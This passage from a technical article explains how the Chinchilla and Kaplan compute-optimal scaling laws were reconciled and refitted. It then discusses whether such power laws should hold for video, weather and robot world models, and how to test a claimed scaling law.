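with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The growth rates depend only on the ratio of α to β. If the two exponents are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute. With the fitted values, N grows as C^0.46 and D as C^0.54. Putting these back into the equation also gives a law for compute, in which the excess loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^(−0.155).

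All three methods therefore imply that model size and training data should grow about equally. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and train on about 3.2 times as many tokens, whereas the 2020 rule gave factors of 5.4 and 1.9. Equal growth keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, at about 20 by the first method. A model of GPT-3's size should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as GPT-3 did. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and more than 200 times Gopher's compute.

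### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, so it could test the new rule directly. The three methods put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and the team chose 70 billion for Chinchilla.

According to the fitted equation, Gopher was trained on too little text. Its size term is about 0.05 nats and its data term about 0.22, so most of its reducible loss, the part that scaling could still remove, came from the shortage of data. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.09 and 0.14. The predicted loss falls from 1.97 for Gopher to 1.92 for Chinchilla, which cuts the reducible loss by a sixth with no extra training compute.

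Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly everything the team measured. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It was better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of language problems, it averaged 65.1% compared with Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse on four tasks. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tasks where the team compared them. Because Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, it needed much less computation to run.

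A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed both figures in March 2022 with no more compute than Gopher, so a forecast based only on the growth of compute would have missed the improvement.

The comparison is convincing but imperfect. DeepMind also changed the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), the tokenizer and the mix of training text. Because Chinchilla was trained on more internet text, its training data may also have included more of the test passages, so the team gave less weight to the pure language-modeling results. Most importantly, there were only two runs at this scale, and none at scales between them and the much smaller models used in the fit.

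*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares the loss equations from the 2020 and 2022 papers. It estimates that switching to the Chinchilla split helps a model on the scale of GPT-2 as much as using 1.75 times the compute, and one on the scale of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, as much as using four times the compute. These estimates come from fitted curves rather than paired training runs, but they suggest that the 2020 advice wasted a larger share of compute on larger models.

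### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the cause was the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, with the rate falling to zero only after about 130 billion tokens. To estimate the results of shorter training, they used losses from earlier in these runs, when the rate was still high. A run planned to end at such a point would have reached a lower loss, so the 2020 curves made short training look worse than it was.

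This explanation was reasonable but mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then removed the differences between the studies one at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. On RefinedWeb, a collection of web text, the exponent for the best model size changed as follows:

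| Setup | Exponent for N |
|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because the 2020 figure included a correction for inefficient batch sizes. Without that correction, Kaplan and colleagues found 0.88.

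The output layer turns the network's final features into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left out this layer's compute along with the embeddings. The omission understates compute by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest, which changes the curve's slope.

The warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model in the 2020 study. This was often longer than the best training length for a small model, so small models had to train too long just to complete it. Once budgets were large enough for this not to matter, the best number of tokens grew slowly, and nearly all further compute seemed best used for larger models. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of model parameters.

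The last correction concerns batch size. With half a million tokens per update, the best small models were trained for only a few hundred updates. After tuning the batch size and learning rate for each model size, Porian and colleagues got an exponent within 0.6% of 0.5 and an optimal model size for Chinchilla's compute budget within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. They used a constant learning rate, so the result does not require the decay that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed. Decay is still useful in practice because it lowers the loss.

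Pearce and Song reached a simpler explanation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, mainly from the two papers' published numbers. They approximated the total number of parameters as

total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N excludes embeddings. A network with a million parameters by the 2020 count has about 5.7 million in total, while one with a billion has about 1.05 billion. By the 2020 count the second is 1,000 times larger, but by the full count it is only about 180 times larger. Leaving out embeddings thus exaggerates how fast the best model size grows, which is why their simulation of the 2020 study came out close to 0.73. The effect disappears for large models. To check the explanation, they also trained five tiny models, and the same runs gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

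The largest cause is the same in both accounts, and learning-rate decay plays a small role in both. Pearce and Song took the corrected figure of 0.73 as their target, so they had less to explain and did not identify the warm-up problem. Porian and colleagues ran experiments at about the scale of the 2020 study, using about 1,000 times as much compute as Pearce and Song, so their fuller list of causes is better supported.

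These errors also matter for scaling studies of images and video. Henighan and colleagues extended the 2020 work to other kinds of data and found allocation exponents close to 0.73. Porian and colleagues point out that this study had the same problems with counting compute and with long warm-ups.

### Refitting the Chinchilla equation

The 2022 paper had an error of its own. Its third method gave a slightly different split from the other two, with an implausibly small margin of error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated without access to the original data. They took a published scatter plot, in which the position of each point shows model size and compute and its colour shows the loss, and recovered 240 of the runs from the image file. Then they fitted the same equation again:

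| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for N | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter for Chinchilla | about 70 | about 20 |

The original equation was supposed to justify Chinchilla's design, but it predicted that a smaller model trained on 70 tokens per parameter would be optimal at Chinchilla's compute budget. DeepMind had used 20. The refit equation agrees with the other two methods and with the ratio DeepMind used.

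Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. First, the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. A lead author of the 2022 paper confirmed this. The early stop also explains the narrow range that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. The second cause was rounding. The paper reported β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

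The refit has its own uncertainties. Besiroglu and colleagues read the losses from colours in an image, which is accurate only to about 0.01 nats, and they left out five runs with very little data for their size. The standard error of B is over half its value. The exponent for N is much more certain, at 0.51 with a standard error of 0.02. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original results against several kinds of disturbance and also concluded that the advice on compute allocation is robust.

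### Skaling and the link between size and data

The 2022 equation assumes that the benefit of more data does not depend on the size of the model. If that is true, the mixed second derivative of the loss with respect to model size N and data D is zero everywhere. In August 2026, Videau and colleagues at Meta tested this by estimating the derivative from Farseer, a public grid of 404 training runs. It was nonzero throughout and mostly negative, which means that a larger model usually gains more from additional text.

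The extra exponent in their *Skaling* equation, k, allows for this:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, the equation of Videau and colleagues is the Chinchilla equation. They found values of k between 0.31 and 0.45 on Farseer and on their own grid of 134 runs. In the hardest test on their grid, they predicted three runs that were larger in both parameters and data than any run used in the fit. The average error was 5.2% for the Chinchilla equation and 0.7% for theirs. On the corresponding test with Farseer, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.5% and 2.3%. On the original Chinchilla data, k was close to 1 and the extra exponent brought little improvement.

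The 2020 joint equation, which also links size and data, would not be a good alternative. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports tests in which both equations were fitted to runs with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then used to predict loss at other ratios. The 2020 equation explained on average 50% of the variation in loss, compared with 78% for the 2022 equation, although part of the gap came from fits in which the optimizer barely changed the constants.

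*Skaling* has two consequences for forecasters. The first is that the estimated floor, E, drops when k is free to vary, from 1.75 to 1.14 on the grid that Videau and colleagues trained and from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data can't distinguish a high floor from a slow decline towards a low one. Videau and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the loss could fall to almost zero.

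The best split of compute between model size and data is also unsettled again. The formula for it has the same form as before but different constants. On the Farseer data, the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, and direct estimates from the runs agree, but on the other grid it rises. For budgets ten times beyond the Farseer data, the ratios given by the old and new equations differ by about a factor of ten. Twenty tokens per parameter is therefore best understood as a result for DeepMind's data and models in 2022, and a developer with different data would have to measure the ratio again.

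### Why the power law survived and the advice did not

The exponent in the allocation rule changed from 0.73 to 0.50 and may change again. Over the same period, researchers kept finding that loss falls as a power of compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published exponents for this relationship. Nearly all are about 0.05 when the fit has no floor, as in 2020. When the fit includes a floor, the exponent for the loss above it is higher, about 0.154 for Chinchilla. Pearce and Song showed that these figures are compatible. They generated data from the 2022 equation, fitted it with the 2020 method, and got 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had found for the same measure.

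The relation between loss and compute survived the correction because, near the optimum, loss hardly depends on how compute is split between model size and training data. According to the refitted equation, at Gopher's compute budget, a model half or twice the best size would have a loss only about 0.005 nats (0.2%) higher. Two laboratories could therefore choose model sizes that differ by a factor of four and still observe almost the same curve of loss against compute. This flatness also makes the best size hard to find. A slightly mistuned small run can shift the estimated best size a long way, and a small error in the exponent becomes a large error in model size after extrapolation over several orders of magnitude.

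In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, two errors also nearly cancelled by luck. Poor tuning raised the loss of small models, while leaving out the output layer lowered their apparent compute, so the uncorrected and corrected loss curves almost coincide. Of their experiments, only the well-tuned one had a loss curve that extrapolated well. They suggest that a predictable curve is itself a sign of good tuning.

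The correct split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores what developers pay to run the model afterwards. A smaller model costs less to run for every user. Many developers therefore train medium-sized models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, even though reaching a given loss this way costs somewhat more in training.

### Returns to pre-training in 2026

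All these laws describe pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since about 2024, laboratories have also put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training and into longer reasoning when people use the model. The strongest models have improved quickly, but this does not show how much of the improvement comes from pre-training.

The scaling law itself implies diminishing returns. At Gopher's compute budget, the refitted Chinchilla equation gives about 0.157 nats of excess loss. Increasing compute tenfold removes 0.053 nats, the next tenfold increase removes 0.035, and the one after that removes 0.023, although each requires ten times as much compute as the last. Data may also limit returns, because compute is growing faster than the supply of good text and a model learns less from text it has already seen.

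Evidence from finished models is weaker. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes recent benchmark gains as consistent but diminishing, and reports that eight frontier models scored within 2.9 percentage points of each other on a measure of how faithful people find their responses. The paper takes this as a sign of a shared limit, but models built at the same time with similar methods and budgets should score about the same whether or not they are near a limit, even if different companies build them.

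Researchers may be able to improve the exponent, so that each further increase in compute lowers the loss by more. Earlier work had mostly found that a better design shifts the curve without changing its slope. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They add layers to the network partway through training, so the early part of the run takes less compute and the later part uses a deeper model. To reach the same loss, a standard transformer needs 1.55 times as much compute at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹. They tested the fitted curve by training a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest compute budget in the fit, and the result matched their prediction.

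They project that the advantage will reach 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOPs, nearly 10,000 times the compute of their largest run. This is a long extrapolation from a small difference in slope. Their new model matches the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the compute. The new design accounts for a factor of only 1.8, so most of that reduction must come from other improvements since 2020.

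Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked at benchmark scores instead of loss. From about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026, they estimated the score that the best models reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models also described newer ones, with an error below 2%. Later models did not score much higher on those four with the same compute, which suggests that much of the progress still came from using more pre-training compute. In mathematics, the attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising, so better methods or data must have contributed as well.

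Better methods may also ease the shortage of text. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, and compared making the network larger with running the same layers several times. Repeating the layers reduced overfitting and needed 2.2 times less compute to reach the best loss of a carefully tuned standard transformer. The dataset was tiny by current standards, and it is not yet clear whether the saving would hold for trillions of tokens.

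## Reasons to expect the same pattern in world models, and reasons to doubt it

The scaling laws described so far come mostly from models of text. A world model predicts images or physical states, and it has to help an agent act. Similar laws might hold for world models because experiments have found power laws in video and other data, and because some theories derive the power law from properties the physical world may share with language. Both the experiments and the theories have weak points, and using a model to act adds further difficulties.

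### Power laws for images, video and mathematics

In 2020, Henighan and colleagues trained nearly the same transformer on images, video, mathematics problems, and images paired with captions. They turned everything into tokens and measured cross-entropy, as for text. A power law with a floor fitted the results for each kind of data except text, where they could not find a floor:

| Data | Floor (nats per token) | Exponent for model size | Exponent for compute | Growth of best model size with compute |
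|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | none found | 0.070 | 0.048 | C^0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 0.19 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | C^0.65 |
| Images with captions | 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.15 | C^0.70 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | C^0.71 |
| Mathematics | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.17 | C^0.69 |

The video data consisted of about 700,000 clips from the web, totaling only 100 hours, an average of about half a second each. A tokenizer turned each frame, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, into 256 tokens, and the transformer predicted 16 frames in a row, or 4,096 tokens. According to the fitted law, growing the model from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the excess loss by 42%, from 0.15 to 0.09 nats per token, but lowers the total loss only from 1.16 to 1.10.

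As with text, the model predicted the next video frame better when it had seen more earlier frames, and this improvement also followed a power law with a floor. Single images showed no such pattern across their pixels. The similarity between video and text is encouraging because a world model also predicts from a history of observations.

But like the driving models, the video model was not a world model, because it received no actions. Its results show only that passive video prediction can follow a scaling law, at least for very short clips at low resolution.

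The experiments also support the form of the law much better than any particular numbers. Raising the resolution of the same pictures from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 pixels nearly halved the exponent for model size. A forecaster therefore can't apply one world model's exponent to another with a different camera or tokenizer.

Henighan and colleagues were most surprised that the best model size grew roughly as C^0.7 for every type of data (last column of the table), which looked like a universal rule. But their study shared some of the flaws that had inflated the 2020 exponent for language, so those flaws may explain part of the agreement. Later work on video games found that the choice of tokenizer can also shift the exponent.

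### Weather as a test of physical dynamics

Weather models are closer to world models in that they predict a physical system, although they don't take actions as input either. A weather emulator predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. To forecast several days ahead, it takes its own predictions as input, so the forecast is a rollout. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) reports that loss fell as a power law in model size for five weather models. Loss also fell as a power law in the amount of data, but at rates that differed between models.

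Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, tested an extrapolation to larger compute budgets. They first trained transformers with up to 457 million parameters on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and found a clear best model size at each budget. They then trained a 385-million-parameter model on 5 times the largest of those budgets and a 1.24-billion-parameter model on 37 times. In both cases, the loss showed signs of levelling off before it reached the predicted value.

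The team suspects that the data ran short. They had roughly 300,000 hourly snapshots of the atmosphere, so the models trained on each one several times, and the resolution of the snapshots may also have limited them. World models could face the same shortage, because recordings of robots and cars are scarce compared with text, and their scaling laws could fail soon after holding over a factor of 1,000 in compute.

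### The dimension of the data

To tell whether a scaling law will carry over to a new kind of data, we need to know why the law arises as well as what experiments have found. According to Lavie and colleagues, a leading hypothesis is that scaling laws reflect the statistical structure of the data.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) relates the scaling exponent to the intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent quantities that matter for a prediction. Suppose a network has to learn a smooth function of these d quantities. It can divide the input space into small cubes of side s and use a simple approximation inside each one. Filling the space takes s^(−d) cubes, and the number of cubes grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d).

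Many networks fit a straight line or flat surface inside each region. The error of a straight-line fit to a smooth curve grows as s², so the squared error grows as s⁴. Substituting for s gives

L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

The same exponent applies to cross-entropy, because a small error in a probability raises the cross-entropy in proportion to the square of the error. If d is 4, a network with 16 times as many parameters can halve the sides of its cubes, which cuts the excess loss by a factor of 16. If d is 17, halving the sides takes 131,000 times as many parameters.

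Physical systems can have very low dimensions. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) estimates from video how many variables describe the motion of several systems. Putting those estimates into the formula gives steep predicted curves:

| System | Estimated dimension | Predicted exponent | Excess loss left after a tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
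| Lava lamp | 5.0 | 0.8 | 16% |
| Fire | 8.0 | 0.5 | 32% |

For the web video that Henighan and colleagues used, the dimension has to be calculated from the exponent. Their exponent of 0.24 implies a dimension of about 17, and the driving exponent of 0.2125 implies about 19. These figures only restate the exponents unless someone measures the dimension separately.

Sharma and Kaplan did measure the dimension separately for other kinds of data. They trained small networks to imitate randomly generated functions of 2 to 19 inputs, and 4 divided by the exponent closely matched the measured dimension. The formula also worked for a simple image classifier. For language, the 2020 exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of 53, but measurements inside a GPT-2 model gave 90 or more. This is consistent with the theory, because 4 divided by the dimension is only a lower bound on the exponent, and unusually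 simple structure in the data can make the loss fall faster.

The mismatch is larger than these figures suggest, because the formula describes the loss above the floor and the 2020 fit had no floor. The Chinchilla fit did have one, and its exponent of 0.34 implies a dimension of only about 12. For language, then, the theory gives a very loose bound rather than a useful prediction.

Sharma and Kaplan found that when a function was the sum of independent parts, the exponent depended on the most complicated part, not on the total number of inputs. Adding more objects to a scene might therefore leave the exponent unchanged, as long as the objects don't interact. They also found that power laws end sooner when the dimension is low. A model of one simple machine could improve very quickly with size and then stop improving, and we would learn little from it about how a model of a whole city improves.

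The variety of the data matters for a similar reason. The measured dimension was about 7 within a single passage of text, compared with at least 90 across many passages. If the same is true of video, a robot model trained in one room would have a steeper scaling curve than one trained in many homes.

### Many rare patterns

Another explanation starts from how often each item a model must learn appears in the data. Hutter's learner memorizes items and fails only on new ones. If the item ranked k by frequency occurs in proportion to k^(−(α+1)), the learner's error falls with the amount of data D as D^(−α/(α+1)). Word frequencies follow a similar rule, known as Zipf's law. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives an equivalent formula and compares it with experiments at five settings of α. The predicted exponents ranged from 0.23 to 0.52 and the measured ones from 0.24 to 0.55.

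Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply this idea to skills. They assume that a network's knowledge consists of separate units, which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used units first. A unit might be a fact or a rule for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the frequencies follow the same power law and the network has learned the first n units, its excess loss comes from all the rarer ones:

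L − E ∝ Σ k^(−(α+1)) over k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α)

If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the exponent for model size is α. If the network needs a certain number of examples to learn each unit, n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1), as in Hutter's model.

Michaud and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial task made up of 500 subtasks. The network learned individual subtasks abruptly, but its average loss fell smoothly as a power law. They also grouped 10,000 predictions from real language models by the similarity of the parameter changes that would improve them. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24. The theory implied a slope of −1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result only weakly supports the theory.

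Measured exponents conflict with the theory, which predicts a smaller exponent for data than for model size because α/(α+1) is always smaller than α. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size, and Sharma and Kaplan note that the data exponent is usually slightly larger. Michaud and colleagues also say the assumption of separate units is probably their riskiest, because the loss on most individual tokens falls gradually.

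For video, the theory predicts a power law if the frequencies of situations roughly follow Zipf's law. This seems likely for ordinary footage, in which cars mostly keep moving and cups mostly stay where they are, while crashes and spills are rare. Some evidence comes from games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) finds that board positions follow Zipf's law in games of Connect Four and Pentago played by AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. If the theory is right, a driving model's average loss could keep falling even though the model still hasn't learned how collisions unfold.

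The dimension and frequency theories predict different results for simple physical systems. If a pendulum involves only a few regularities, all about equally common, Hutter's frequency formula gives an exponential fall in error, not a power law, while Sharma and Kaplan's dimension formula gives a steep power law. For varied footage, both allow a slow power law, so finding one would not show which theory is correct.

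### Explanations that need no special data

Random-walk experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that scaling laws may not depend on a power law in the data. For walks on a network of about 8,000 points, they measured exponents of about 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for data, far higher than for language. If world models follow scaling laws for similar reasons, their exponents could also be very different from those of language models.

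Liu and Gore (2026) go further in *Neural Scaling Universality*, arguing that the exponents come from the design of transformers and that data mostly changes the constants that multiply the power laws. The softmax, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, makes the training signal fade when only a few continuations are likely, and this gives the loss an exponent of 1/3 in training time. The network's width and depth contribute two more terms, which combine into an exponent of 1/3 for model size. When compute C is split optimally between model size and training time, the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6).

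These values fit several families of language models reasonably well. If the argument extends to video, a world model that predicts image tokens should have the same exponents as a language model, and researchers would only need to measure the constants. The existing figures don't clearly support this. For video, the compute exponent of 0.14 is close to the predicted 0.17, but the model size exponent is 0.24 instead of 0.33. For 32 × 32 images, the exponents are 0.10 for compute and 0.13 for model size. Poor tuning could have lowered the 2020 figures, and image tokens may have too many likely values for the argument to apply. Models that predict features or remove noise from video don't output probabilities through a softmax, so it is even less clear that they should have the same exponents.

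### Unpredictable detail

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, has long argued that predicting pixels is the wrong task for a world model. A camera on a car records the movement of every leaf beside the road. Nobody could predict most of this detail, and a driver doesn't need it. A model trained to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on this detail. He therefore proposes predicting the features of an encoder that can leave it out.

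*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows how much an image can contain beyond the physical state. A colour video of a pendulum at 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 values per frame, but two variables, the angle and its rate of change, describe the motion completely. The paper also reports that predictions from a small set of learned variables stayed stable over long rollouts, whereas models with larger internal representations often produced a blur or an empty background after a few steps.

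The loss of a pixel or image-token model has the same imbalance. With 256 tokens per frame, the floor in the 2020 video fit is about 260 nats per frame, while a billion-parameter model has only about 22 nats of excess loss. Henighan and colleagues estimate that reducing the excess on the last frame of a clip to a few nats would take around 10 trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs. Even then, the loss would not show how much of the improvement came from predicting objects better and how much from predicting texture better.

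Part of the objection depends on the type of loss. A model that makes one prediction and minimizes squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which is blurry. Subramanian and colleagues describe this problem in weather models, which smooth out fine structure in a chaotic atmosphere. An image-token model can give each outcome its own probability, and a diffusion model can generate one outcome at a time. Neither has to blur its predictions, although both still use capacity on irrelevant detail.

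The best evidence against LeCun's conclusion comes from image classification. Henighan and colleagues trained models to predict the pixels of 32 × 32 images, then trained them further to name the object in each image. Classification error kept falling as a power law in model size, even above about 10 million parameters, where the pixel loss was close to its floor. The last small improvements in pixel prediction evidently came with useful knowledge about objects. However, naming an object in a still picture is easier to relate to pixels than predicting how it will move, and the models needed labelled examples to use what they had learned. The result shows that models can learn useful things by predicting pixels, but not that this is as efficient as predicting features.

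### Actions change the data

A scaling law predicts the loss on data like the training data. For a language model, a developer can set aside some text and test on it. An agent that uses a world model chooses actions that determine what it sees next, so the data changes if the agent changes its behaviour as it learns. Sharma and Kaplan mention this as a reason their theory may be hard to apply to reinforcement learning.

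Planning makes the problem worse because a search for the actions with the best predicted outcome tends to pick actions whose outcome the model overestimates. Rollouts cause a related problem even without an agent. As Subramanian and colleagues explain, a weather model trains on real states but has to forecast from its own imperfect predictions, which differ from anything in its training data.

Researchers can avoid the first difficulty by training on a fixed set of recordings, as Pearce and colleagues did with a video game. The actions are then another input, and there is no obvious reason they would prevent a power law. The resulting law applies to situations like those in the recordings.

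There is also some evidence that improvements carry over to unfamiliar data. Kaplan and colleagues found this for different kinds of text, and Henighan and colleagues found it for mathematics problems harder than any in training. The loss on the harder problems fell smoothly as models grew. Models with the same loss on the training problems did about equally well on the harder ones regardless of size, so size helped only by lowering that loss. If world models behave the same way, a lower loss on recordings should usually mean a lower loss in new situations, though the scaling exponent could differ.

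Developers can also train a model on its own rollouts. Subramanian and colleagues did this in a short final phase of training, which reduced the errors of longer forecasts but also made the predictions smoother. Even with these methods, a world model still needs to be tested with an agent choosing the actions, because a planner, unlike a harder set of mathematics problems, tends to pick actions that exploit the model's mistakes.

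### Rewards do not improve smoothly

People usually care less about a world model's loss than about how well an agent performs with it. In reinforcement learning, the usual measure of performance is the average reward per episode, which often follows no simple curve. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of StarPilot, a shooting game in which the player gets one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 takes little more. The score can therefore rise sharply while the agent's skill improves steadily.

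To get around this, Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with a measure they call intrinsic performance. They trained a family of agents of different sizes and found the least compute any of them needed to reach a given score. If that minimum is 10¹⁵ FLOPs for an average of 15 points, every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵. The agents stay in the same order, but the gaps between them now reflect how hard each score is to reach.

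By this definition, the best performance at each compute budget always follows a power law in compute, so that part is not a discovery. The experimental finding concerns the way performance I depends on model size N and on the number of interactions with the environment, n:

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^(α_N) + (n₀/n)^(α_n)

Here N₀, n₀ and the exponents are constants. This is essentially the equation Kaplan and colleagues used for language models' learning curves, with I^(−β) in place of the loss. The new version fitted three simple video games, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and a digit-recognition task, once the team left out the start of training.

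Hilton and colleagues show that learning from reward can follow a regular pattern even when the score doesn't. But their measure, intrinsic performance, is defined only for scores that some agent in the family has already reached. This is a serious limit for forecasters, who can't use the measure to predict the score of an agent better than any in the family. They can still estimate how much less experience a larger model would need to reach a known score.

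Some tasks have a measure that scales smoothly without this transformation. In CoinRun, which the agent either wins or loses, Hilton and colleagues used the ratio of failures to successes. On the easy version, this ratio fell with intrinsic performance as I^(−0.40), so ten times the compute on the efficient frontier cuts it by about 60%. For Dota 2, a rating based on the chance of beating other players worked well except at the highest levels.

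A world model learns from prediction errors, so irregular rewards don't count against a scaling law for its loss. They do matter to anyone using that loss to predict success at a task. A failure-to-success ratio like the one for CoinRun might suit robot tasks that end in success or failure. Zholus and colleagues report grasping success rates of 60% and 67% for their two model sizes, which give ratios of 0.67 and 0.49. Testing whether the ratio follows a power law would take results from several more sizes.

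## How to test a claimed scaling law

Theory does not settle whether a given world model follows a scaling law, so readers have to judge each claim by the experiments behind it. Published papers often leave out the details needed to do this. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) reviewed 51 papers on scaling, most of them about language models. Of these, 45 stated a fitted law, but only 28 described how they fitted it and 19 provided the analysis code. Most did not meaningfully check the law.

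A law that passes the first five tests below is good enough to forecast a loss. To forecast how useful a world model will be, it must also pass the last two.

### 1. A named loss over a wide range of compute

Readers can't use a paper's exponent unless the paper states what its loss measures, in which units and on which held-out data, and what the horizontal axis counts. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues reviewed, only 36 defined the variables in their equations and only 29 described the evaluation.

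The runs should also span several orders of magnitude in compute, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch of a logarithmic plot. Researchers have not agreed on a minimum range, or on how far beyond the tested range a law can be trusted. In most of the reviewed papers, the largest model trained had fewer than a billion parameters. Of the papers that reported the number of points in their fits, most used fewer than 50, and one used four.

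A simple check is to drop the largest runs and fit again. A law fails if this changes the fit substantially. Li and colleagues trained models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When they kept only those up to about 100 million, the best ratio of tokens to parameters changed substantially. On the interactive web page *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, readers can lower the largest compute budget used in a fit. As they lower it, the predictions for held-out runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs get worse, and then the fit collapses.

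The runs also need to cover different ways of dividing compute between model size and training data, because the choice of runs can largely determine the result. When Li and colleagues fitted only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated optimum for large budgets was below 18. It was above 22 when they fitted only runs with at least 22.

### 2. Proper tuning at every size

The best learning rate and batch size depend on the size of the model. If a study uses the same settings for every model, some will have a higher loss than they should. This makes the curve too steep if those models are small and too flat if they are large.

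Li and colleagues found that the best learning rate for their 12-million-parameter models was four times the best rate for their billion-parameter ones. Using a single rate for all sizes greatly changed the fitted law, and the result depended on which rate they used. Similar tuning mistakes partly explain why the 2020 advice on model size was wrong.

The safest remedy is to search for good settings at every size, but this takes a lot of compute. Videau and colleagues instead used a published formula that sets the learning rate and batch size from the number of parameters and training tokens. Such formulas come from language models, so a world-model team would first have to check that they work for video or robot data.

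A single learning rate for all model sizes is a warning sign. So is a best setting at the edge of the range searched, because a better one may lie outside it.

### 3. A power law that beats its rivals

A made-up example shows what can happen when a team considers only one curve. Suppose a world model's loss truly follows

L = 0.20 + 0.10·C^(−0.3)

with compute C in some convenient unit. A team trains models at C = 1, 10 and 100 and measures their losses without any noise. It then draws a pure power law, L = 0.30·C^(−0.062), through the two end points:

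| Compute C | True loss | Pure power law | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.260 | +4% |
| 100 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.213 | 0.195 | −8% |
| 10,000 | 0.206 | 0.169 | −18% |

The power law misses the middle point by only 4%, and the three points lie almost on a line on a logarithmic plot. But at C = 10,000 it predicts 0.169, well below the floor of 0.20, and its exponent is wrong by a factor of almost five.

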